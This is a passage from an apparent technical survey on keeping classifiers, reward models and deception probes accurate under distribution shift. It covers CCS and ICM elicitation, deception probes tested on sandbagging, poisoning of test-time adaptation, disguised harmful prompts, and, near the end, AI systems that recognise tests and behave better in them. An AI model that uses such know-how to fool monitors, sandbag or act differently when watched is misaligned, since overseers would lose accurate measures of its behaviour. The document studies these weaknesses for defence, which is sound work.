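The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

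Without step 3, a probe could reach a loss of zero from the final word alone, by giving every "true" version a probability of 1 and every "false" version a probability of 0.

Farquhar and co-authors objected in 2023 that CCS can still find features other than truth. Suppose each prompt mentions a professor who accepts or rejects the claim. Exactly one version of each claim agrees with the professor, so a probe that detects agreement also achieves zero loss, however often the professor is wrong. "Correct" and "agrees with the professor" fit the data equally well, like the two rules in the second section. Which one the probe learns depends largely on how strongly each affects the activations.

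The loss is also the same for a probe for truth and its exact opposite, since reversing every answer of a consistent probe leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and co-authors reported the better of the two directions, but identifying it requires labels. A handful of labelled claims would be enough if the probe is accurate. For a useless probe, choosing the better direction guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%, which makes the probe look slightly better than it is.

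### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = a × Σ ln P(label | input, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to a label given the other labeled examples, and a sets the weight of the first term. The sum is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can infer from the examples. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

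There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps changes that raise the score and, mainly early in the search, some that lower it.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels ICM found. The table compares the accuracy of these models, CCS probes, and models fine-tuned on existing labels.

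| Task | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM nearly matched the correct labels on the first two tasks. On the third, where the standard was the majority vote of four people, it beat training labels from a single annotator per pair. The researchers used labels to choose the best layer and direction for CCS, but adjusted ICM's weight a based only on how quickly the search progressed.

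When Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, results got worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better, even where those labels are wrong. If so, an evaluator trained on ICM's labels would reproduce any difference between the model's concept of a good answer and the operator's.

One task was designed to make that difference as large as possible. In each pair of poems, one mentioned the sun, and that poem was always the "better" one. The language model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. No unsupervised method could have found this preference, because neither the poems nor the instruction revealed it, though a few labelled pairs might have.

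ICM did much better when the model had already learned the desired concept. The researchers used it to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and trained a reward model on those labels. They then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and trained a second assistant using a reward model based on high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A third reward model did the scoring, so the result doesn't show that people liked the assistants equally.

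### Political leaning and toxicity instead of the requested label

ICM's successes were on standard benchmarks. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that such benchmarks are too easy in three ways: they rarely contain a feature that stands out more than truth, their classes are balanced, and every question has a definite answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and tested the following methods on pretrained Llama 3.1 models.

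| Method | How it works | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Asks the model directly | None |
| Bootstrapped prompt | Puts the model's own labels for other target examples in the prompt, over several rounds | None |
| CCS | Minimises the loss above on target data | None |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uses the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most | None |
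| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from statements that compare two numbers | Easy task |
| Combined probe | Minimises the CCS loss on target data plus the error on the easy task | Easy task |
| Ensemble | Adds up 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, weighted by agreement with one another or by success on the easy task | None, or easy task |

The easy-to-hard probe is an ordinary source classifier, and the combined probe is unsupervised domain adaptation in the strict sense. The bootstrapped prompt is a substitute for ICM because it produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute in earlier tests.

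Even the unsupervised methods benefited from some labels. The researchers chose the layer for the probes by CCS performance on ordinary GSM8K problems, and the sign of each unsupervised probe by its AUROC. An operator without labels would have to guess both.

In the first test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from a pair. The researchers then added a misleading feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. When the prompt attributed that solution's answer to a professor, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of grammatical tense changed it by less than 2.

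The second test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, the answers from every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched the political labels better.

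The third test used comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except the bootstrapped prompt matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched sexual explicitness. An operator could therefore ask for one label and get confident, consistent answers without noticing that they fit a different label.

Canavan and colleagues attribute these results to *salience*, meaning how prominent a feature is to the model. This is plausible, but they inferred the salience of political leaning and toxicity from the same results it is supposed to explain. Without a separate measure of salience, an operator cannot predict which feature will dominate in a new dataset.

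They also tried a remedy from Laurito and co-authors (2024) that clusters the pairs of activations and normalises each cluster separately. This removes the misleading feature if the clusters correspond to it. On the problems that included a professor's opinion, the remedy did not appreciably improve on ordinary normalisation for either CCS or PCA.

### Training sets with almost no malicious examples

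In monitoring, nearly all available examples are usually harmless, which is a problem for methods that look for the direction of greatest variance. If the two classes occur in shares p and 1 − p, the variance due to the difference between them is proportional to 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for balanced classes but 0.04 for a 99:1 split. Almost any other difference between the inputs can then account for more variance.

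CCS also has a problem if every claim is true, because every "true" version is then correct and every "false" version is incorrect. Step 3 should therefore remove truth along with the final word. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA probes did perform much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, the probes performed as well as with balanced data, or better. By the same argument they should have failed here too, and Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising.

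A more realistic test used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. In the safe sequences, the agent was trying to complete an administrator's task. In the malicious ones, it was also trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set, and the test measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

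When 99% or 100% of the target examples were safe, no method that learned from the target data had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe does not use that data, so the imbalance could not affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. CCS reached 0.75 on the smaller model when the data were balanced. Whether it was better to use source labels or target inputs therefore depended on the model and the class proportions, and the operator would not know the proportions.

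These figures may be too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have scored higher by detecting that model's commands.

Resampling the training set to balance its predicted classes, as in class-conditional matching, could help. Canavan and colleagues mention this option but do not test it, and they warn that the rough labels it requires could track the wrong feature. A developer who has a few labeled malicious examples can train a probe on them directly, as a later section describes.

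### Confident answers to questions without one

A good evaluator should give intermediate scores to claims that have no right answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They measured *relative confidence*, which is the variance of the scores within the maths solutions as a share of the variance in an equal mixture of both kinds of claim:

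relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(mixture)

If correct solutions score 1, an equal number of incorrect ones score −1 and all opinions score 0, the variance is 1 for maths and ½ for the mixture, so relative confidence is 100%. If half the opinions instead score 1 and the other half −1, the mixture's variance rises to 1 and relative confidence falls to 50%.

Every method without access to the correct target labels stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems. The bootstrapped prompt ranked the solutions well, but its predictions were just as confident on the opinions. CCS mostly separated the two datasets, giving one high scores and the other low ones, so its clusters were clear but unrelated to truth. The researchers acknowledge that such an abrupt mixture of topics is unrealistic and made this mistake more likely.

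Ensembles and combined probes sometimes did better than other methods, as with the PolitiFact statements, but none was reliable across the three challenges. An ensemble whose members agree will still be wrong if most of them respond to the same misleading feature. Number comparisons also give little information about which differences between political statements to ignore. The study did not include methods that fine-tune the language model, so it doesn't show whether the full ICM procedure would do better.

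A probe trained on the correct target labels, with a target of 0.5 for opinions, separated true solutions, false solutions and opinions. The activations therefore contained the information that the other methods failed to use.

### A deception probe that used the wrong directions

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found a similar gap in probes trained with source labels. The source data were responses in role-playing scenarios, labelled honest or deceptive. The targets included cases of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly, and reports that concealed insider trading. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

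The source probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers reduced the activations to the 100 principal components that varied most in the source data and trained new probes on target labels. These probes reached AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950 on the three targets tested. The activations therefore contained the signal, but the source probe relied on the wrong directions.

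Yoo and Skapars then looked for components on which a probe could learn from source labels and still work on the target. One method used target labels. It repeatedly added the component that raised the target AUROC most, stopping when further additions hardly helped. The other method used no target data. For each component, a language model read the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how well that difference would generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that were rated 6 out of 10, the highest rating given, in each of two runs.

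| Components available to the source-trained probe | Data used to choose them | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (full activations) | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 with the best descriptions | Source examples | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 found by search | Target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible gain on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. On a third target, where the model had to confirm its account of the insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left too little room for improvement to compare the methods.

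Simpler ways of choosing components did not work reliably. Choosing those with the most variance matched the search only on the third target, so the strongest differences between source responses were not the ones that carried over. Choosing those the source probe weighted most did no better than using all the activations. Even the components that best separated the target classes did worse than chance on sandbagging when the probe learned their weights from source data. This may be because some of them point towards deception in one dataset and honesty in the other.

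The descriptions help because the language model that rates them uses knowledge of what deception is, just as a human reader uses knowledge of what "harmful" means in the two-rules example. Source and target activations alone would not show which contrast concerns deception and which concerns a style of role-play. But the evidence comes from one language model and one source dataset, and nobody has checked whether the components affect the model's behaviour as their descriptions suggest.

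### Deception probes under changes of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on answers that Gemma 3 models of four sizes gave to factual questions. A system prompt told the models to answer either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. On ordinary answers, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

The direction in which the activations varied most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while the top five directions together gave at least 0.91. A linear probe on the full activations, which scores answers along a single direction, was nearly perfect. The best direction is therefore different from the direction of most variance, which is the one a clustering method would be most likely to find. Kumar takes the gap between one direction and five as evidence that deception has no single direction, but the probe's result counts against that.

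Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, about chance, for the largest, with 27 billion. Adding labelled answers in four of the styles to the training data raised the largest model's AUROC on the other four to 0.983.

Most of the rise in AUROC from 0.485 to 0.983 came with a change in the layer that Kumar's probe read. At the new layer, a probe trained without styled answers already had an AUROC of 0.921 on those four styles, so the labelled styled data added about 0.06. Choosing the layer by its performance on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem, since several layers can look nearly perfect there.

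The probes may also detect something other than deception. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes gave these examples high scores too, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in both models that Kumar checked. They could be detecting an intention to deceive or just the instruction itself, and the data cannot show which.

Transfer to other kinds of deception was even worse. For the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset of answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the probe separates the classes fairly well but ranks them in the wrong order.

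### Updating the model under a classifier

When a developer replaces the language model that computes embeddings, the same inputs can get different embeddings. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings of online comments, then artificially changed the embeddings and left the classifier as it was.

The AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.5 once the added noise reached a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 in each dimension. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 80%. Confidence would therefore have been a poor warning sign, as it was for the collapsing classifiers in the previous section.

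However, the changes were much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1°. But independent noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. The embedding has length 1, so the noise rotates it by roughly 31°. They also report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because adding a fixed vector shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and should leave their ranking almost unchanged.

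The researchers did not test any real model update, and they acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. They also report that toxic and harmless comments were harder to separate in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the difference may not be due to instruction tuning.

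The study therefore gives developers a reason to test a classifier after each update, but it does not estimate how often updates break classifiers. If an update does break one, a developer who still has the labelled source texts can run them through the new model and retrain the classifier on the new embeddings. The existing labels still apply because the texts have not changed, so this requires no new labels or adaptation method.

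### Target text for reward models

Unlabelled target text can also help an evaluator before it learns any preferences. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan et al., 2025) trains a reward model in two stages. The model first learns to write two responses to each prompt, using pairs without preference labels, then learns from labelled pairs which response people prefer. The first stage teaches it what responses in a domain look like, without assuming that clusters of responses correspond to good and bad ones.

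To measure the effect of target text, the researchers adapted the reward model to summaries. In the second stage, they trained every version in the table on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries.

| 100,000 unlabelled pairs used in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None (an ordinary reward model) | 56.5% |
| General responses, without summaries | 67.4% |
| General responses, including summaries | 71.6% |
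| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Replacing general text with target text raised accuracy by 7.3 points. This is good evidence that unlabelled target data makes a small set of target labels more useful, but it does not show how much the data would help without those labels.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained language models, not evaluators, to summarise text in a target domain without human preference labels. The source domain was Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries. The target domain was news articles with human-written summaries, so the target data were not entirely unsupervised.

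The table gives the share of news articles for which a language-model judge preferred a Llama model's output to the human summary. Training for every version of the model ends with direct preference optimisation, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model.

| Training | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Source summaries, then source preferences | 58.1% |
| Target summaries, then source preferences | 56.8% |
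| Source and target summaries mixed, then source preferences | 68.5% |
| Target summaries, then source summaries, then source preferences | 65.6% |
| A stronger model's summaries and pseudo-preferences, source posts | 62.9% |
| A stronger model's summaries and pseudo-preferences, target articles | 78.5% |

Training on target summaries alone did not help, but it did when the model also trained on source summaries, either in the same stage or afterwards. The order of separate stages mattered even without preference training. The share was 56.4% when the target summaries came first and 35.2% when they came last. An operator could not have known this without evaluating the results on target articles.

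Pseudo-preferences worked much better. A larger "teacher" model wrote a summary of each article, and the researchers labelled it as better than the human one. Using the same teacher on source posts gained only 4.8 points over human source preferences, compared with 20.4 on target articles, so most of the benefit came from the target domain rather than the teacher's quality.

The trained models also copied the teacher's habits. About 10% of their summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries, and repeated summaries of the same article became nearly identical in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues note that the judge did not detect this, because each summary was fluent on its own. The teacher wrote the preferred summary in every pseudo-labelled pair, so a reward model trained on them could label every pair correctly just by recognising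 the teacher's style.

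## When someone shapes the target data on purpose

In a *deliberate shift*, someone who gains from a classifier's errors changes the target data to cause them. A new microphone or dialect also changes the data, but regardless of which errors follow. An attacker looks for the worst cases described in the second section, which an operator can often dismiss as unlikely when the shift isn't deliberate.

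Deliberate shift takes three forms, and each breaks a different assumption.

| What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| Someone plants inputs that distort the adaptation | The statistics of the target pool describe the new conditions |
| Someone makes harmful inputs resemble harmless ones | Inputs in one cluster share a label, and each class looks the same as in the source |
| An AI system behaves differently when it detects a test | The unlabelled data come from the conditions in which the evaluator will be used |

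*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between the first two for clustering. In its terms, *poisoning* spoils the clusters as a whole, while *obfuscation* hides some inputs in an existing cluster and leaves the others roughly as they were.

### How far planted inputs move a mean

Suppose the ordinary values of a feature average 0 in both source and target, and someone plants inputs at 10 until they make up 5% of the target pool. The pool's mean is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A method that interpolates with a weight α of 0.4 passes on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In general,

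shift in the adapted mean = α × planted share × distance of the planted inputs from the ordinary mean

The formula doesn't limit the distance, so a tiny share of the pool can move the mean just as much if it is further away. If only 0.1% of the pool is at 500, the mean still moves by 0.5. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prove in *MedBN* that a single planted input can move a mean by any amount.

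Planted inputs distort the variance even more, because each one contributes the square of its distance from the mean. If the ordinary values have a variance of 1, the planted 5% raise the pool's variance to 5.7. A batch-normalisation layer that used this figure would shrink the differences between ordinary inputs to about 42% of their usual size. CORAL+ does not prevent this, because it blocks only decreases in variance.

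### What limits the damage, and what it costs

An operator can limit each of the three factors in the formula to some extent. The table compares a smaller α and a median with the plain mean by how far the adapted value moves. It assumes that ordinary values follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and that the source value is 0.

| Estimate | 5% planted at 10 | All ordinary inputs shift by 3 | 20% of ordinary inputs shift by 3 |
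|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, α = 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Mean, α = 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Mean, α = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Median, α = 1 | 0.07 | 3 | 0.32 |

A small α reduces useful adaptation by the same proportion as the damage. If new conditions add 3 to every score, the evaluator's threshold should move from 4 to 7. With an α of 0.4 it moves only to 5.2, and with an α of 0.1 it moves to 4.3. Harmless prompts now score around 5, so at 4.3 the evaluator flags nearly all of them.

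The limit also depends on what α multiplies. In the example, interpolating with a fixed source value never passes on a shift of more than 0.2. Many test-time methods instead move a running average towards each new batch. If the average moves 10% of the way each time and every batch contains the same planted share, it shifts by 0.05 after one batch, 0.33 after ten and nearly 0.5 in the long run.

The planted inputs move the median by only 0.07, whether they sit at 10 or at 10,000. But if 5% of genuine posts are in a dialect that puts them at 10, the pool is identical to the poisoned one, so the median barely reflects those real users either. The median is also noisier than the mean. For bell-shaped data, the median of 100 values is about as precise as the mean of 64.

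Park and colleagues replace the mean with the median in batch-normalisation layers. They prove that the median's movement stays bounded as long as attackers control less than half of the values. That movement need not be small. If attackers planted 45% of the pool in the example, the median would move by 1.3.

Their method still measures spread as the average squared distance from the median. In the example, the planted 5% would raise that figure to about 5.9, so using the median protects the estimate of the centre but not the spread. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which defended strongly but reduced accuracy a lot. They report that their chosen version beat other defences across three image collections, seven adaptation methods and four attack scenarios, with little loss when nobody attacked.

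Another option is to limit the distance itself. The speaker recognition method in the fourth section scales every vector to length 1, so no two vectors are more than 2 apart. Planted vectors that make up 5% of the pool can then move its mean by at most 0.1, or 0.04 with an α of 0.4. However, scaling removes any information in a vector's length. The method also whitens the vectors before scaling them, so attackers could still distort the mean and covariance used for whitening.

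### Attacks on models that adapt during use

A fixed classifier processes each input separately, but when a classifier normalises with batch statistics, one user's inputs can change the answers that other users get. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measured how much damage this allows. The attacker in the paper knows the model's parameters and, like a malicious insider, can read the other images in the batch but cannot change them.

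In the main test, the attacker tried to make the classifier assign a particular wrong label to one ordinary image. With 10 planted images in a batch of 200, or 5%, the attack succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials on ImageNet-C, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded in only 23% to 26% of trials with the same share of planted images, and it took 40 planted images to reach 83% to 93%. The method that only recomputed the statistics was at least as vulnerable as Tent and the other methods that also trained parameters, because this attack worked through the statistics.

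Another version of the attack was designed to cause as many errors as possible. When 10% of the images in each ImageNet-C batch were planted, Tent's error rate on the ordinary images rose from 45.5% to 75.0%.

Wu and colleagues tested interpolation with the source statistics as a defence. Lowering α from 1 to 0.4 made attacks less successful and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images, but lowering it further reduced accuracy. They combined this with *adversarial training*, which trains the source network on images altered to cause errors. With both defences and 10% of the batch planted, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time. With adversarial training alone and 16% of the batch planted, it still succeeded in over 70% of trials.

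An attacker can do damage with much less knowledge. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who sees neither the model's parameters nor its outputs, but knows the adaptation method and has data similar to the training data. One of the methods attacked, DUA, keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics. Ten planted images lowered the accuracy of a 100-class DUA network on uncorrupted photographs from 76.2% to 41.8%.

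The damage did not last once ordinary images returned. A DUA network with 10 classes had 66% accuracy on blurred images after receiving 500 planted images and then 500 ordinary blurred ones, but 44% when the planted images came last. Planted inputs accumulate in a running average, but their effect fades as new inputs arrive. Ordinary data beforehand gave little protection. In a network using test-time training, 5,000 ordinary images raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 planted ones then lowered it by 22.6 points.

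Cong and colleagues tried four defences. Three of them (reducing the number of colours, compressing the images, and randomly resizing and padding the images) failed to stop the decline. The fourth, adversarial training, stopped it but lowered ordinary accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

### How realistic the attacks are

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier tests made the attacker's task too easy. A cloud service does not normally show users its current parameters or one another's inputs, and an attacker cannot usually fill the whole input stream before adaptation starts. The attacker in their tests knows the initial model, sees the model's answers to its own inputs, and shares the stream with other users.

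They modified earlier attacks to meet these conditions and added two of their own. The table gives error rates on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C, where the unadapted network had an error of 43.8%. EATA, like SAR, skips inputs with high entropy.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Most damaging earlier attack | More damaging of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
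| EATA | 18.0% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 18.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation is more robust than researchers had believed. The results support this for the earlier attacks, none of which made any of these four methods worse than not adapting. They also support it for CoTTA, whose error rose by less than 2 points under every attack in this test. But they don't support it for Tent, because one of the new attacks left it far worse than the unadapted network under the same realistic conditions.

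Adapting can still be better than not adapting, even under attack. On ImageNet-C, the worst attack raised Tent's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, but the unadapted network's error was 82.1%. An operator deciding whether to adapt therefore has to weigh the size of the ordinary shift against the likely damage from an attack.

Su and colleagues added the features of the better methods to plain entropy minimisation one at a time to find out which ones protect those methods. One of their two new attacks plants images that the model classifies confidently but wrongly, and the other plants images that the model is uncertain about.

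| Method | Error under the confident attack | Error under the uncertain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation alone | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| + skipping uncertain inputs | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| + consistent answers for altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| + slowly averaged teacher | 20.2% | 19.8% |

Skipping uncertain inputs helped much less against the confident attack. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in tests where attackers controlled 20% of each batch. The planted images tended to have low entropy and made up at least 15% of the images that passed the filters. Comparing altered copies worked better, probably because cropping a planted image or changing its colours weakens its effect.

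These defences have drawbacks under ordinary shift. A filter may skip the inputs that the new conditions have changed most, using altered copies multiplies the computation, and a slowly changing teacher takes longer to adapt to a sudden change. CoTTA uses both the copies and the slow teacher, and it had the lowest error in the table when there was no attack, so the loss of accuracy was small on this benchmark.

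All of these experiments used image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust every pixel of an input by tiny amounts. Text doesn't allow such fine adjustments, and most language models don't use batch statistics. Success rates may therefore be very different for adaptive text evaluators, but the experiments still give a good reason to test them for poisoning.

### Planted inputs that break up clusters

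A few inputs can also change which groups a clustering algorithm finds. Biggio and colleagues tested *single-linkage* clustering, which measures the distance between two clusters by their closest pair of points. Their attacker knows the data, the features and the algorithm, and can add points but not alter existing ones.

With 1% of the data planted, the attack split a cluster of handwritten digits into about 34 pieces. The same number of random points split no clusters, so a test with random noise would not have revealed the problem. The attack was weaker on records of malicious software. With 5% planted, the best attack split the most fragmented cluster across an average of 2.8 clusters, compared with 1 for random points.

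The test favoured the attacker, who knew everything, but it also favoured the algorithm. For the digits, Biggio and colleagues let the algorithm choose the number of clusters that best preserved the original grouping, but an operator under attack would not know that grouping.

Fragmentation would be a serious problem for the speaker recognition method, which works worse with too many clusters than with too few. If one person's calls end up in several clusters, the system is more likely to reject genuine callers. The method averages over all pairs instead of using the closest pair, so a few planted recordings should have less influence, though Biggio and colleagues did not test averaging. Interpolating with the source covariances would limit the damage further.

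### Poisoned labels in domain adaptation

Methods that keep the labelled source data give attackers another way to interfere. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) added mislabelled images to the source data instead of planting unlabelled ones in the target data. They added one image for every ten target images.

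In one test, a domain-adversarial network adapted from one collection of handwritten digits to another:

| Images added to the labelled source data | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| None | 92.2% |
| Mislabelled source images | 93.4% |
| Mislabelled target images | 1.0% |

Mislabelled source images had little effect because the many correct source labels outweighed them, but the planted labels were the only ones the network had for the target domain. Random guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 1% means the network had systematically matched target digits with the wrong source digits. Accuracy also fell, from 93.9% to 1.9%, in a version that gave the domain classifier the class predictions as well.

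The theory in the second section explains why training did not correct the error. Mehra and colleagues prove that when the source error is zero and the features match exactly, the target error equals the rate at which the source and target labelling rules disagree on those features. The planted labels increase this disagreement, which can't be measured during training, so training reduces only the source error and the feature mismatch.

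In the version of the two-rules example where only about 100 of the 10,000 source labels reveal the right rule, someone who controlled those labels could make the wrong rule fit the data perfectly.

Pretraining reduced the damage in another test. A network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted from Amazon product images to photographs from a digital SLR camera fell from 84.1% to 59.8%. A more direct defence is to control who supplies labels. A platform that automatically treats users' complaints about wrong flags as correct labels, for example, lets attackers supply labels. Checking complaints first would prevent this, but it would also remove a cheap source of labels for new conditions.

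### Harmful inputs that resemble the harmless cluster

Robust averages do not protect against harmful inputs that look ordinary, because there are no outliers to ignore. Label-shift correction also fails here, although it worked in the third section. There, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 flagged 18% of prompts, and the formula correctly estimated that 10% were harmful.

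Suppose instead that 20% of prompts are harmful and the true-positive rate has fallen to 0.5. The classifier then flags 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% of prompts. The formula still estimates that 10% are harmful, because it assumes the true-positive rate is constant.

| | True-positive rate of 0.9 | True-positive rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of prompts | 10% | 20% |
| Flagged share | 18% | 18% |
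| Estimated harmful share | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 56% |
| Harmful prompts missed, as a share of all prompts | 1% | 10% |

The classifier misses ten times as many harmful prompts, but someone who reviewed only the flagged prompts would see a slight improvement.

A better statistical test may not reveal the problem either. If half of the harmful prompts have exactly the same features as harmless ones, the classifier flags 90% of the undisguised half and 10% of the disguised half, so its true-positive rate falls to 0.5. The target pool then looks like a mix of 10% harmful and 90% harmless prompts from the source. Label shift would produce exactly this mix, so comparing the pool with the reweighted source data shows no mismatch. Expectation-maximisation on the same data also gives 10%.

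Reweighting by type of input has a similar weakness. The 5% error rate on English prompts in the third section applies to ordinary prompts, but an attacker who finds a kind of prompt the classifier gets wrong can send only that kind. The error rate on English prompts can then rise even if their share of the data stays the same.

Self-training can let more harmful prompts through because it treats disguised ones as examples of harmless prompts. Suppose harmless prompts score up to 2.5, undisguised harmful prompts score at least 5.5, and the threshold is 4. If some disguised harmful prompts score 3.9, the classifier labels them harmless, and retraining moves the threshold to 4.7, halfway between 3.9 and 5.5. Disguised harmful prompts that score 4.5 now pass too. Limiting how far the threshold can move from its source value would limit this effect, but it would also prevent the classifier from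 following a genuine shift of 3 points.

Biggio and colleagues note that disguised spam and malicious software still have to do their job, which limits how attackers can disguise them. Similarly, a harmful prompt must get a harmful response to succeed, so checking responses may expose an attack that the prompt hides. Suppose a second classifier checks responses at the usual rates, flagging 90% of harmful ones and 10% of harmless ones. If 20% of exchanges are harmful, it flags 26% of them, and the formula gives 20%. The gap between this and the first classifier's 10% would be a warning. Agreement would be weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker might have disguised both the prompt and the response.

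The second classifier also adds false alarms. If the two make independent errors and the system blocks an exchange when either one flags it, the share of harmless exchanges blocked rises from 10% to 19%.

### AI systems that recognise a test

Developers can also use adapted evaluators to monitor an AI system's behaviour. They might adapt a probe or judge to unlabelled transcripts from tests, then use it in deployment. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in both settings. If the system can recognise tests and behaves better in them, it shapes the target data itself.

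Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of deployment tasks, but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests and treats the rest as deployment, it misbehaves in 20% × 10% = 2% of the test transcripts. A label-shift correction could estimate that 2% perfectly and still understate the deployment rate by a factor of five. Collecting more test transcripts would make the estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 10%.

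The adapted evaluator would then be too lenient. If half of its source examples showed misbehaviour, correcting its probabilities for a 2% share would make it flag a transcript only when the original probability exceeds 98%, whereas the correct threshold for deployment is 90%. Clustering would also work less well, because there would be few examples of misbehaviour to group, and the clearest division in the activations might be between recognised and unrecognised tests.

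The poisoning studies above do not cover this case, and their defences do not address it. The transcripts accurately record what the system did, but they come from the wrong setting. There may be no outliers, planted inputs or false labels.

One way to limit the problem is to make tests hard to distinguish from deployment. If a system misbehaves more often in deployment, its misbehaviour is itself a clue to the setting. Someone who guessed "deployment" whenever it misbehaved, and "test" otherwise, would be right on this share of an equal mixture:

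accuracy = ½ + ½ × (misbehaviour rate in deployment − misbehaviour rate in tests)

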